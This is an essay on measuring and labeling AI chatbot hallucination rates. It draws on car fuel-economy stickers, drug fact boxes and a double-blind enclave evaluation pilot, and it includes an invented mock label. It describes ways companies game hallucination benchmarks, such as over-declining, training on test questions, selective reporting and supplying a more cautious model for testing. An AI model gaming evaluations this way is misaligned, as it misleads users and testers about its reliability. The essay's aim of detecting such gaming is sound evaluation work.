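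Writing good new questions is also difficult. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) argues that developers know much more clearly how to raise scores than testers know how to make meaningful tests of the best models.

### Coverage and unannounced tests

Some gaming is easy to expose without keeping the test secret. If the share of questions the model answered is printed beside the error rate, readers can tell when it declines too much. They can detect vagueness from the share of partial answers, and brevity from the number of claims per answer. They could not use any of these figures to detect training on the test or selective reporting of results.

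To find out whether customers get the model that the company tested, a tester can open an ordinary account, keep the default settings and ask the questions without telling the company. The company then can't prepare a special version for the test unless it can recognize the tester's account or questions, as some carmakers' software recognized emissions tests. However, the tester gives up control, because the company may change the product partway through the test and receives every question.

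### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way to test a company's model without showing the company the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that previously either the tester had to give the company its prompts or the company had to give the tester its model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and they are the company's most valuable secret.

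The pilot used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Two organizations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used unreleased AILuminate prompts from MLCommons, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, coordinated the work.

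Trask and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. The company prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The tester prepares its prompts and its own code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no extra access.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and checks the fingerprint against the software they agreed on. Neither sends anything secret until it matches.
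4. If their code has to fit together, they can exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to work with.
5. Each side uploads its code and secret material over an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out confidential parts, but the software allows those parts to use only approved operations that can't send data out.
7. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them, and shuts down.

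Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses, and the testers couldn't see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used only the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset.

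The pilot mainly showed that the procedure works when both sides have real secrets to protect. Trask and colleagues published no scores for Gemini, and the prompts concerned dangerous content such as weapons and self-harm, so the pilot doesn't show how often the model hallucinates. They reported that the enclave added less than 5% in computing overhead. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

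The testers still had to trust Google to some extent. Some of the code that runs Gemini is proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect everything. A Google service also checked and signed the enclave's fingerprint. An enclave generally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against them, and here the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model.

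A double-blind test of hallucination would keep the questions from leaking, but a company could still game the rate by putting a more cautious version of its model in the enclave than the one it sells, or by training on similar questions beforehand. Web search would be hard to include, because the model's queries would leave the enclave and could reveal the questions. A tester who wants a rate with search on therefore has to use the public version and accept that the company may see the questions.

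### When pressure on the rate helps users

Some pressure to lower a published rate is good for users. Most tests reward guessing, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason models keep guessing. A test that deducts points for wrong answers gives developers a reason to train models to answer "I don't know" instead. Users then get fewer false answers, even if a company only wants to improve its ranking.

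The benefit of declining more often depends on which number the company is trying to improve. The filter that declined half of the canal model's attempts cut its published hallucination rate from 37.5% to 10.7% but also cut its net score from 45 to 22.5. To raise the net score by declining more, the model has to withhold answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. A user should want that if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

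Gemini 4 Argon gave 5 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and about 15 fewer wrong ones, which shows that a developer can give up some right answers to avoid more wrong ones. Google may have been trying to score well on the test or to serve its users, but the result on those questions is better for anyone who minds a wrong answer at least a third as much as they value a right one.

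## What an honest consumer label would need

A car uses much more fuel on a cold morning in traffic than on a clear highway, but the fuel economy sticker on a new car sums up its fuel use in a few numbers. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required these stickers since the 1977 model year. In *Fuel Economy Labeling of Motor Vehicles* (2006), EPA says the sticker should let buyers compare cars and predict roughly how much fuel they will use. It admits that the sticker had worked better for comparing cars than for predicting fuel use.

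### How the car label works

The test takes place indoors with the car's drive wheels on rollers. A driver watches a screen and matches the speed set for each second. The city test imitates a commute in 1960s Los Angeles, covering 11 miles at an average of about 21 miles per hour. The highway test covers 10 miles and never goes above about 60 miles per hour. For decades the sticker's figures came from only these two tests, both run at 75°F with gentle acceleration and no air conditioning. By 2006, about a third of the driving that researchers recorded in California and Kansas City fell outside the speeds and accelerations of the two tests.

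In 1984 EPA dealt with the mismatch by cutting every city result by 10% and every highway result by 22%. From the 2008 model year it added three more tests: fast driving at up to 80 miles per hour, hot weather with the air conditioning on, and a cold start at 20°F. It weighted the tests by how often drivers meet those conditions, and took off another 9.5% for hills, wind and other conditions that can't be reproduced on rollers. City estimates fell by about 12% on average, but those for many hybrids fell by 20% to 30%. The old test had therefore favored hybrids over ordinary cars and misled buyers who only wanted to compare cars.

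EPA still kept to the laboratory, because a repeatable test gives every car the same "common yardstick". But the results are comparable only if the rules fix every setting that matters. In the cold test, carmakers had been free to leave the heater off. When EPA had three cars tested both ways, running the heater and defroster lowered fuel economy by 6% to 18%. The agency made the heater compulsory and specified when the driver should change the fan speed, partly to prevent gaming. The rules for an AI test would similarly need to fix reasoning effort and web search.

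The sticker also has a combined figure, weighted 55% city and 45% highway. EPA's analysis of the miles people drive pointed to 43% and 57%. The agency kept the old weights because commenters found the new ones unintuitive and because a tax on inefficient cars already used 55/45. The combined figure therefore rests on a convention, and drivers who know their own mix can get a better estimate from the separate city and highway figures.

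The units on fuel economy labels caused trouble too. *Revisions and Additions to Motor Vehicle Fuel Economy Label* (2011), a joint rule by EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes the "MPG illusion". Replacing a car that gets 14 miles per gallon with one that gets 17 saves about as much fuel over the same distance as going from 33 to 50, though few people would guess it. The agencies added gallons per 100 miles to the sticker. Accuracy can create a similar illusion for AI products, since a rise from 98% to 99% looks trivial but halves the errors, so an AI label should show the error rate.

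### The gap between test and road

*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compared European cars' official carbon dioxide emissions, which depend on fuel use, with their emissions on the road. Under the old official test, real emissions were 4% above the official figure for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% above it for cars registered in 2016. A new test began to replace the old one in 2017, and since 2021 new cars have had to carry meters that record the fuel they burn. In data from nearly 8 million cars, the gap was 18% for those registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023.

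Those figures leave out plug-in hybrids, whose real emissions were about five times the official value in 2023, mainly because the official calculation greatly overestimates how much people drive on electricity. In AI testing terms, its task mix is wrong. As an invented example, suppose an ordinary car is officially rated at 130 grams per kilometer and a plug-in hybrid at 30. On the road they would emit about 155 and 150. A 19% gap for every car would leave their relative emissions unchanged, but here the hybrid's advantage shrinks from 100 grams per kilometer to about 5.

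Carmakers have also published wrong figures. In the United States, manufacturers test their own cars, usually prototypes, and EPA repeats about 15% to 20% of the tests, according to *How Vehicles Are Tested*. In 2012, EPA audited production cars from many manufacturers with its own coastdown tests, which measure the forces that slow a coasting car. It found that Hyundai and Kia had overstated fuel economy by one to six miles per gallon, depending on the car. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia* describes an allegation that the companies chose favorable results from a large number of tests instead of averaging them, a complaint also made about AI testing.

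Hyundai and Kia corrected the ratings and set up a program to repay owners for the extra fuel. In the settlement they agreed to pay a $100 million penalty and spend about $50 million to prevent a repeat by reorganizing the group that certified emissions, revising their test protocols and auditing later models. Europe's reforms go further in checking cars after they are sold. The European Commission explains that national authorities must now test cars already in use to verify the official values. Díaz and colleagues also want the Commission to tighten a manufacturer's future emissions target if its gap grows.

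### What people understand from a box of numbers

The car label shows how to run a test, but the drug facts box offers more evidence on whether readers understand the result. The physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin developed the box, a one-page table that puts a drug's benefits and harms side by side as numbers.

They tested the box in two trials, described in HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*. One had 231 participants and covered heartburn drugs, and the other had 219 and covered drugs for preventing heart disease. Some participants saw advertisements with the box, and others saw them with the usual summary. According to WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?*, 68% of those with the box chose the better heartburn drug, compared with about 30% of those without it. Dartmouth Medicine reported that in the prevention trial, 72% of those with the box correctly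 identified how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of those without it. Of those without the box, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

These effects are large, but the comparison was with the fine print in drug advertisements, which is easy to improve on. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review, concludes that most consumers can understand numbers in this form and make better decisions with them, but Woloshin co-wrote it. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* notes that a guideline on health information made no clear recommendation on fact boxes because it could include only two small trials of them. The evidence is good enough to justify copying the format, but the format still needs testing.

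In *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side-effects information*, a study of Australian medicine leaflets, readers often confused how likely a side effect was with how severe it was. Many overlooked the information on benefits until the researchers pointed it out. People tended to imagine a larger benefit when that information had no numbers. One participant suspected that this was a reason to leave the percentage out, since readers might imagine 20% when the true figure was 3%.

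### Where the comparison with cars fails

A chatbot label that lasted a model year, like a car's, would describe a product customers could no longer get. A car's engine is fixed when it leaves the factory, but a company can change a chatbot's system prompt or search tool at any time without renaming the product. New versions can also arrive within months. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

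A chatbot's tasks also differ more than driving conditions do. A car's fuel use rarely changes by a factor of five between city and highway, but on the FACTS tests, Grok 4 Fast's error rate was almost six times as high when it answered from memory as when it used search. A plug-in hybrid, which runs in two very different ways, is a closer match for a chatbot than an ordinary car is.

Hallucination labels differ from fuel-economy labels in two other ways that affect how they should work. A laboratory can calculate fuel use from the carbon in the exhaust, but a hallucination test needs somebody to decide what is false. Drivers also find out how much fuel their car really uses each time they fill the tank, whereas chatbot users who don't notice errors can't discover that the label was too optimistic for them. Somebody else therefore has to check.

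### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has a disclosure duty that looks like the beginning of a label. *Article 15* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them for an appropriate level of accuracy and to declare that level, with the relevant metrics, in the instructions for use. *Recital 74*, which explains the purpose of the duty, ties the appropriate level to what the system is for.

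The duty does not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on July 27, 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 15 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to those under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices.

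Most everyday use of a chatbot falls outside both lists. Where the duty does apply, Article 15 names no metric. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats the meaning of appropriate accuracy as an open question, made harder by the wide range of systems the Act covers. Unless the Commission or a standards body settles it, two providers could declare rates calculated from different totals, and a hospital reading their instructions would have as much trouble comparing those rates as someone reading them in headlines.

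The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies works as a small disclosure rule for health software, but it binds only that company. A label for ordinary users could set a standard format for Norman and colleagues' idea of listing error rates like a drug's side effects.

### A mock label

Every entry below is invented, including the product.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Fernhill Assistant, free plan, default settings, web search on |
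| Tested | November 2–13, 2026, with version 3 of the test |
| Expires | February 13, 2027, or sooner if Fernhill changes the model, its instructions or its search tool |
| What counts as an error | An answer with at least one statement that is false or that its source does not support |
| Questions | 1,000 for each task, each in five wordings |
| Tester | An independent laboratory. Fernhill paid, did not see the questions and could not withdraw the result. People rechecked every answer that the AI judge flagged and a sample of those it passed |
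| Not tested | Languages other than English, images, programming, conversations of more than three replies |
| When to check | Check health answers before you act on them. Open every source it cites. |

| Out of 100 answers | Right and complete | With an error | Likely range for errors | With a serious error | Declined or incomplete | Typical assistant: with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
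| Everyday facts | 91 | 4 | 3–5 | fewer than 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Summarizing your document | 84 | 11 | 9–13 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Health questions | 76 | 9 | 7–11 | 2 | 15 | 12 |
| Finding and citing sources | 58 | 27 | 24–30 | 3 | 15 | 25 |

The product line on the label names a plan and its settings because "Fernhill" alone could mean a paid version at maximum effort. The default settings are the right ones to test because customers who change nothing will get them. If the free and paid plans run different models, each needs its own label.

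The label expires after three months because a shorter period would mean constant retesting, and a longer one would often leave the label on a product that had changed. After a small update, Fernhill might keep its label by passing a quick check on 200 fresh questions per task. That check would catch only large changes, because at an error rate of 9%, the margin of error on 200 questions is about 4 points. The label includes the test version so that buyers can tell when the method has changed, just as EPA put a temporary note on its 2008 and 2009 stickers to tell buyers that the estimates came from new methods.

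The results list right answers beside errors, as the drug facts box lists benefits beside harms, because a product can reduce its errors by giving up some right answers. The "declined or incomplete" column also includes summaries that leave out something essential and answers too vague to use. An answer that is both incomplete and wrong counts as an error.

A list of four tasks is short enough to read and long enough to show that the product is much safer for some things than for others. The body that runs the label should choose tasks that many people do and whose error rates differ widely. Splitting "everyday facts" into history and geography would use up a row and probably tell most people little.

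The range accounts for chance in which 1,000 questions were chosen, and the five wordings keep one lucky phrasing from determining the result. A web page linked from the label can show how many questions the assistant got wrong every time and how many it got wrong only sometimes. The car sticker links to extra detail the same way, with a code that a phone can scan.

The unit is the whole answer because that is what a user reads and acts on. This penalizes products that write long answers, so the web page should also give the hallucination rate per claim and the average number of claims per answer.

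Severity gets its own column because the leaflet readers confused it with likelihood. A serious error is one that could cause injury, a significant loss of money or legal trouble if the user acted on it. Graders will disagree about borderline cases, so the laboratory should publish examples of errors it counts as serious. The column is still useful because the total doesn't show severity. In the mock label, health answers have fewer errors than summaries but as many serious ones.

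Readers need to know who paid for the test and whether the company could have withheld a bad result. They also need a list of what the laboratory didn't test, or they will assume that a good score on English questions covers Portuguese ones. The last line is an instruction, based on the numbers, about which answers to check. "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help readers decide that, because it is true of every row.

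Fernhill could truthfully advertise "fewer than 1% hallucinations" if 0.8% of the claims in its answers to everyday factual questions were false. But if each answer contained about five claims, about 4% of the answers would contain an error. In the label's terms, the advertisement would read: "In November 2026, about 4 in 100 answers to everyday factual questions on our free plan, with search on, contained an error. Another 5 were incomplete or declined. For requests to find and cite sources, 27 in 100 contained an error." A student could learn from this version not to trust the citations.

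### A grade on the front

In 2010, EPA and NHTSA had to choose between a grade and a set of numbers, and they proposed a car sticker with a large letter from A+ to D. A panel of advertising and product experts had told them that buyers look at labels only briefly and had advised the agencies to combine everything into one score. Consumer and environmental groups liked the letter, but most car companies and dealers opposed it. Members of the public who commented were split about evenly.

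The agencies dropped the letter grade, mainly because it could be mistaken for a rating of the whole car, and used a scale from one to ten for fuel economy and greenhouse gases. In their earlier survey of nearly 3,200 new-car buyers, the design with the letter grade was slightly harder to understand but led slightly more people to choose the car with lower fuel costs.

The case for a grade is weaker for an AI product. A gasoline car that burns less fuel per mile also emits less greenhouse gas, so one grade can cover both. But models that do well with supplied documents don't reliably do well with search. In the mock label, Fernhill's four error rates and the typical assistant's both average 12.75%. That average alone would make the two products look identical, although Fernhill made a third fewer errors on everyday facts and over a third more on summaries.

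If the label leaves off the average, websites will calculate their own and may not explain how. The label's web page could instead offer a calculator that weights the error rates by what each person asks for. Someone who asks mostly for facts (80%), with the rest split between summaries and health, would get an error rate of 5.2%. A student who asks for sources half the time, facts 30% of the time and summaries 20% of the time would get 16.9%. The 12.75% average would be of little use to either of them, because it is well above the first rate and well below the second.

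### Absolute rates or a comparison

The strongest argument against absolute hallucination rates is that they depend so much on how hard the questions are. Comparing models' rates on the same questions is more reliable. The EPA similarly tells drivers that their mileage may vary but that its estimates still let them compare cars on the same basis.

A purely relative score also has faults. If every other product improves, one that stays the same will fall from a seven to a four. If every product is bad at citing sources, the best of them will still get a ten, and its users may stop checking its citations. The score also depends on the comparison group. In an example from the 2011 rule, a large car could score seven among large cars while a midsize car with lower emissions scores five among midsize cars. EPA and NHTSA decided to rate all new cars on one scale because people in their focus groups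 shopped across two or three classes on average.

The label should print the product's absolute rate beside that of a typical assistant, as the mock label does. The typical rate is the median for all general assistants tested with the same version. Legal research tools should be rated on the same scale for any task they share with general assistants. Otherwise, a lawyer couldn't tell whether the specialized product was worth its price.

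### Product or model

A label for the underlying model would be cheaper because one test could serve hundreds of products. The model's developer is also the company best able to fix its faults. But customers use the model through products that add their own instructions and search tools, and search alone can halve the error rate.

The consumer label should therefore describe the product. The developer could give companies that build on its model a separate technical sheet with results for each common configuration. They could use the sheet to choose a model, but they couldn't print its figures as their own after changing the settings.

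### Voluntary or required

Compulsory labels can lock in a poor test. In Europe, the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption had grown from 4% to 37% before a new procedure took over, and carmakers had years to tune their cars to the old one. Hallucination tests are much newer than fuel economy tests and will need frequent changes. A voluntary label, however, attracts the companies that expect to do well, and others can drop out, as LexisNexis did from a Vals AI comparison.

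A reasonable first rule, similar to what Texas asked of Pieces, would apply only to companies that advertise a hallucination rate, and would require them to publish the label's fields with it. Once a test has been through a few versions without serious trouble, regulators could require the label for assistants with very large numbers of users and for products sold for medical or legal work. The risk in waiting is that companies with poor results will stop quoting rates. If many companies quote no rate, regulators should act sooner.

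### Who keeps the questions

The EPA can publish its test down to the second because a car can't memorize it, though engineers can still tune a car to suit it, as the dispute over the heater shows. An AI model can memorize published questions, so an AI label needs private ones and someone to hold them.

The company has the best material for a test, since it can see what its users ask, but it would be writing the test for its own product. A government agency would have more authority, and EPA's market research found that people considered the fuel figures more credible when they knew the government was behind them. But some people would distrust an agency that decided what counts as false, particularly on political subjects.

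An independent laboratory under public audit seems the best of the three. Companies could tell it how their users' requests divide among tasks without handing over conversations. It would publish a sample of questions at the start and the full set once it retired them, so that companies and critics could challenge bad ones. It would have to correct any label that a bad question had changed. The auditor could copy the EPA by repeating perhaps 15% to 20% of the tests, using ordinary customer accounts. Double-blind testing could further protect the questions when the product runs without search.

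### Ignored labels, false confidence and small companies

Many people will ignore the label, at least when they sign up. Readers of the Australian leaflets overlooked information printed in them. One remedy is to show the relevant part of the label where it is useful, such as putting the health row beside an answer about a drug dose. A label can also help people who never see it, because reviewers, schools and employers can use it to choose products for others, and companies may improve a result that makes them look bad.

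False confidence is a more serious worry. A user who reads "4 in 100" may stop checking facts, and an official-looking box could make the number more persuasive than it should be. But users already judge a chatbot's reliability by its fluent style and its advertisements. The label will do harm if it leaves them more trusting than they should be, and researchers can measure that before anyone adopts it.

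Labeling would burden small developers, but how much depends on how precise the label has to be. Four tasks with 1,000 questions in five wordings produce 20,000 answers. At five minutes each, grading them by hand would take almost 1,700 hours, so the full test needs an AI judge and a laboratory that can spread its costs. A small company could ask 300 questions per task in a single wording and have people grade all 1,200 answers in about 100 hours. If its error rate on health questions was 9%, its label would show a range of 6% to 12%, compared with 7% to 11% on Fernhill's. A company that sells a tool for one task would need only one row on its label, which would take about 25 hours of grading.

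That option is fair to small companies only if readers understand that a wide range means a less certain result, not a worse product. Whether they understand this also needs to be checked with users.

### Testing the label on users

EPA and NHTSA began with 32 focus groups, in which 256 people discussed what they wanted and what confused them. The agencies then ran a survey to find any serious flaw in the proposed stickers, showing each person only one design. An AI label should go through the same two stages, with a stricter second stage.

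Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, provide a template. They assigned 2,305 UK residents, matched to the census, to read about a medical treatment in either a table or plain text. They then tested what people understood and what they later recalled. They registered their plan in advance so they couldn't pick a favorable measure afterwards.

A trial of the Fernhill label could compare four groups, each shown either no label, the advertisement's single figure, a letter grade or the full label. Each group would need about 390 people for the trial to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in correct answers. The researchers could set three kinds of task.

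1. Participants choose between two products for a described person, such as a student who needs sources. This shows whether they use the right row.
2. They estimate how many of 100 health answers contain an error, and how many contain a serious one. This shows whether they have confused likelihood with severity.
3. They work through 20 real answers from the assistant, some of them wrong, and can look up as many as they like at a small cost in time. The researchers count the errors they miss and the sound answers they check needlessly.

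The last task matters most, because a person can pass a comprehension test and still trust the wrong answers. It should include a few answers about images, which the label lists as untested. If people who saw the full label check these answers less often than people who saw no label, the label is creating unjustified confidence, and the designers should change it before adoption.

Such a trial can't show whether the laboratory's rates match the rates customers get. The label also needs a check on real use, like Europe's fuel meters. Each year the auditor could ask a random sample of users for permission to grade some of their conversations, then publish the gap between the rate in those conversations and the rate on the label. If the gap grew, or differed widely between products, the test would need to change.
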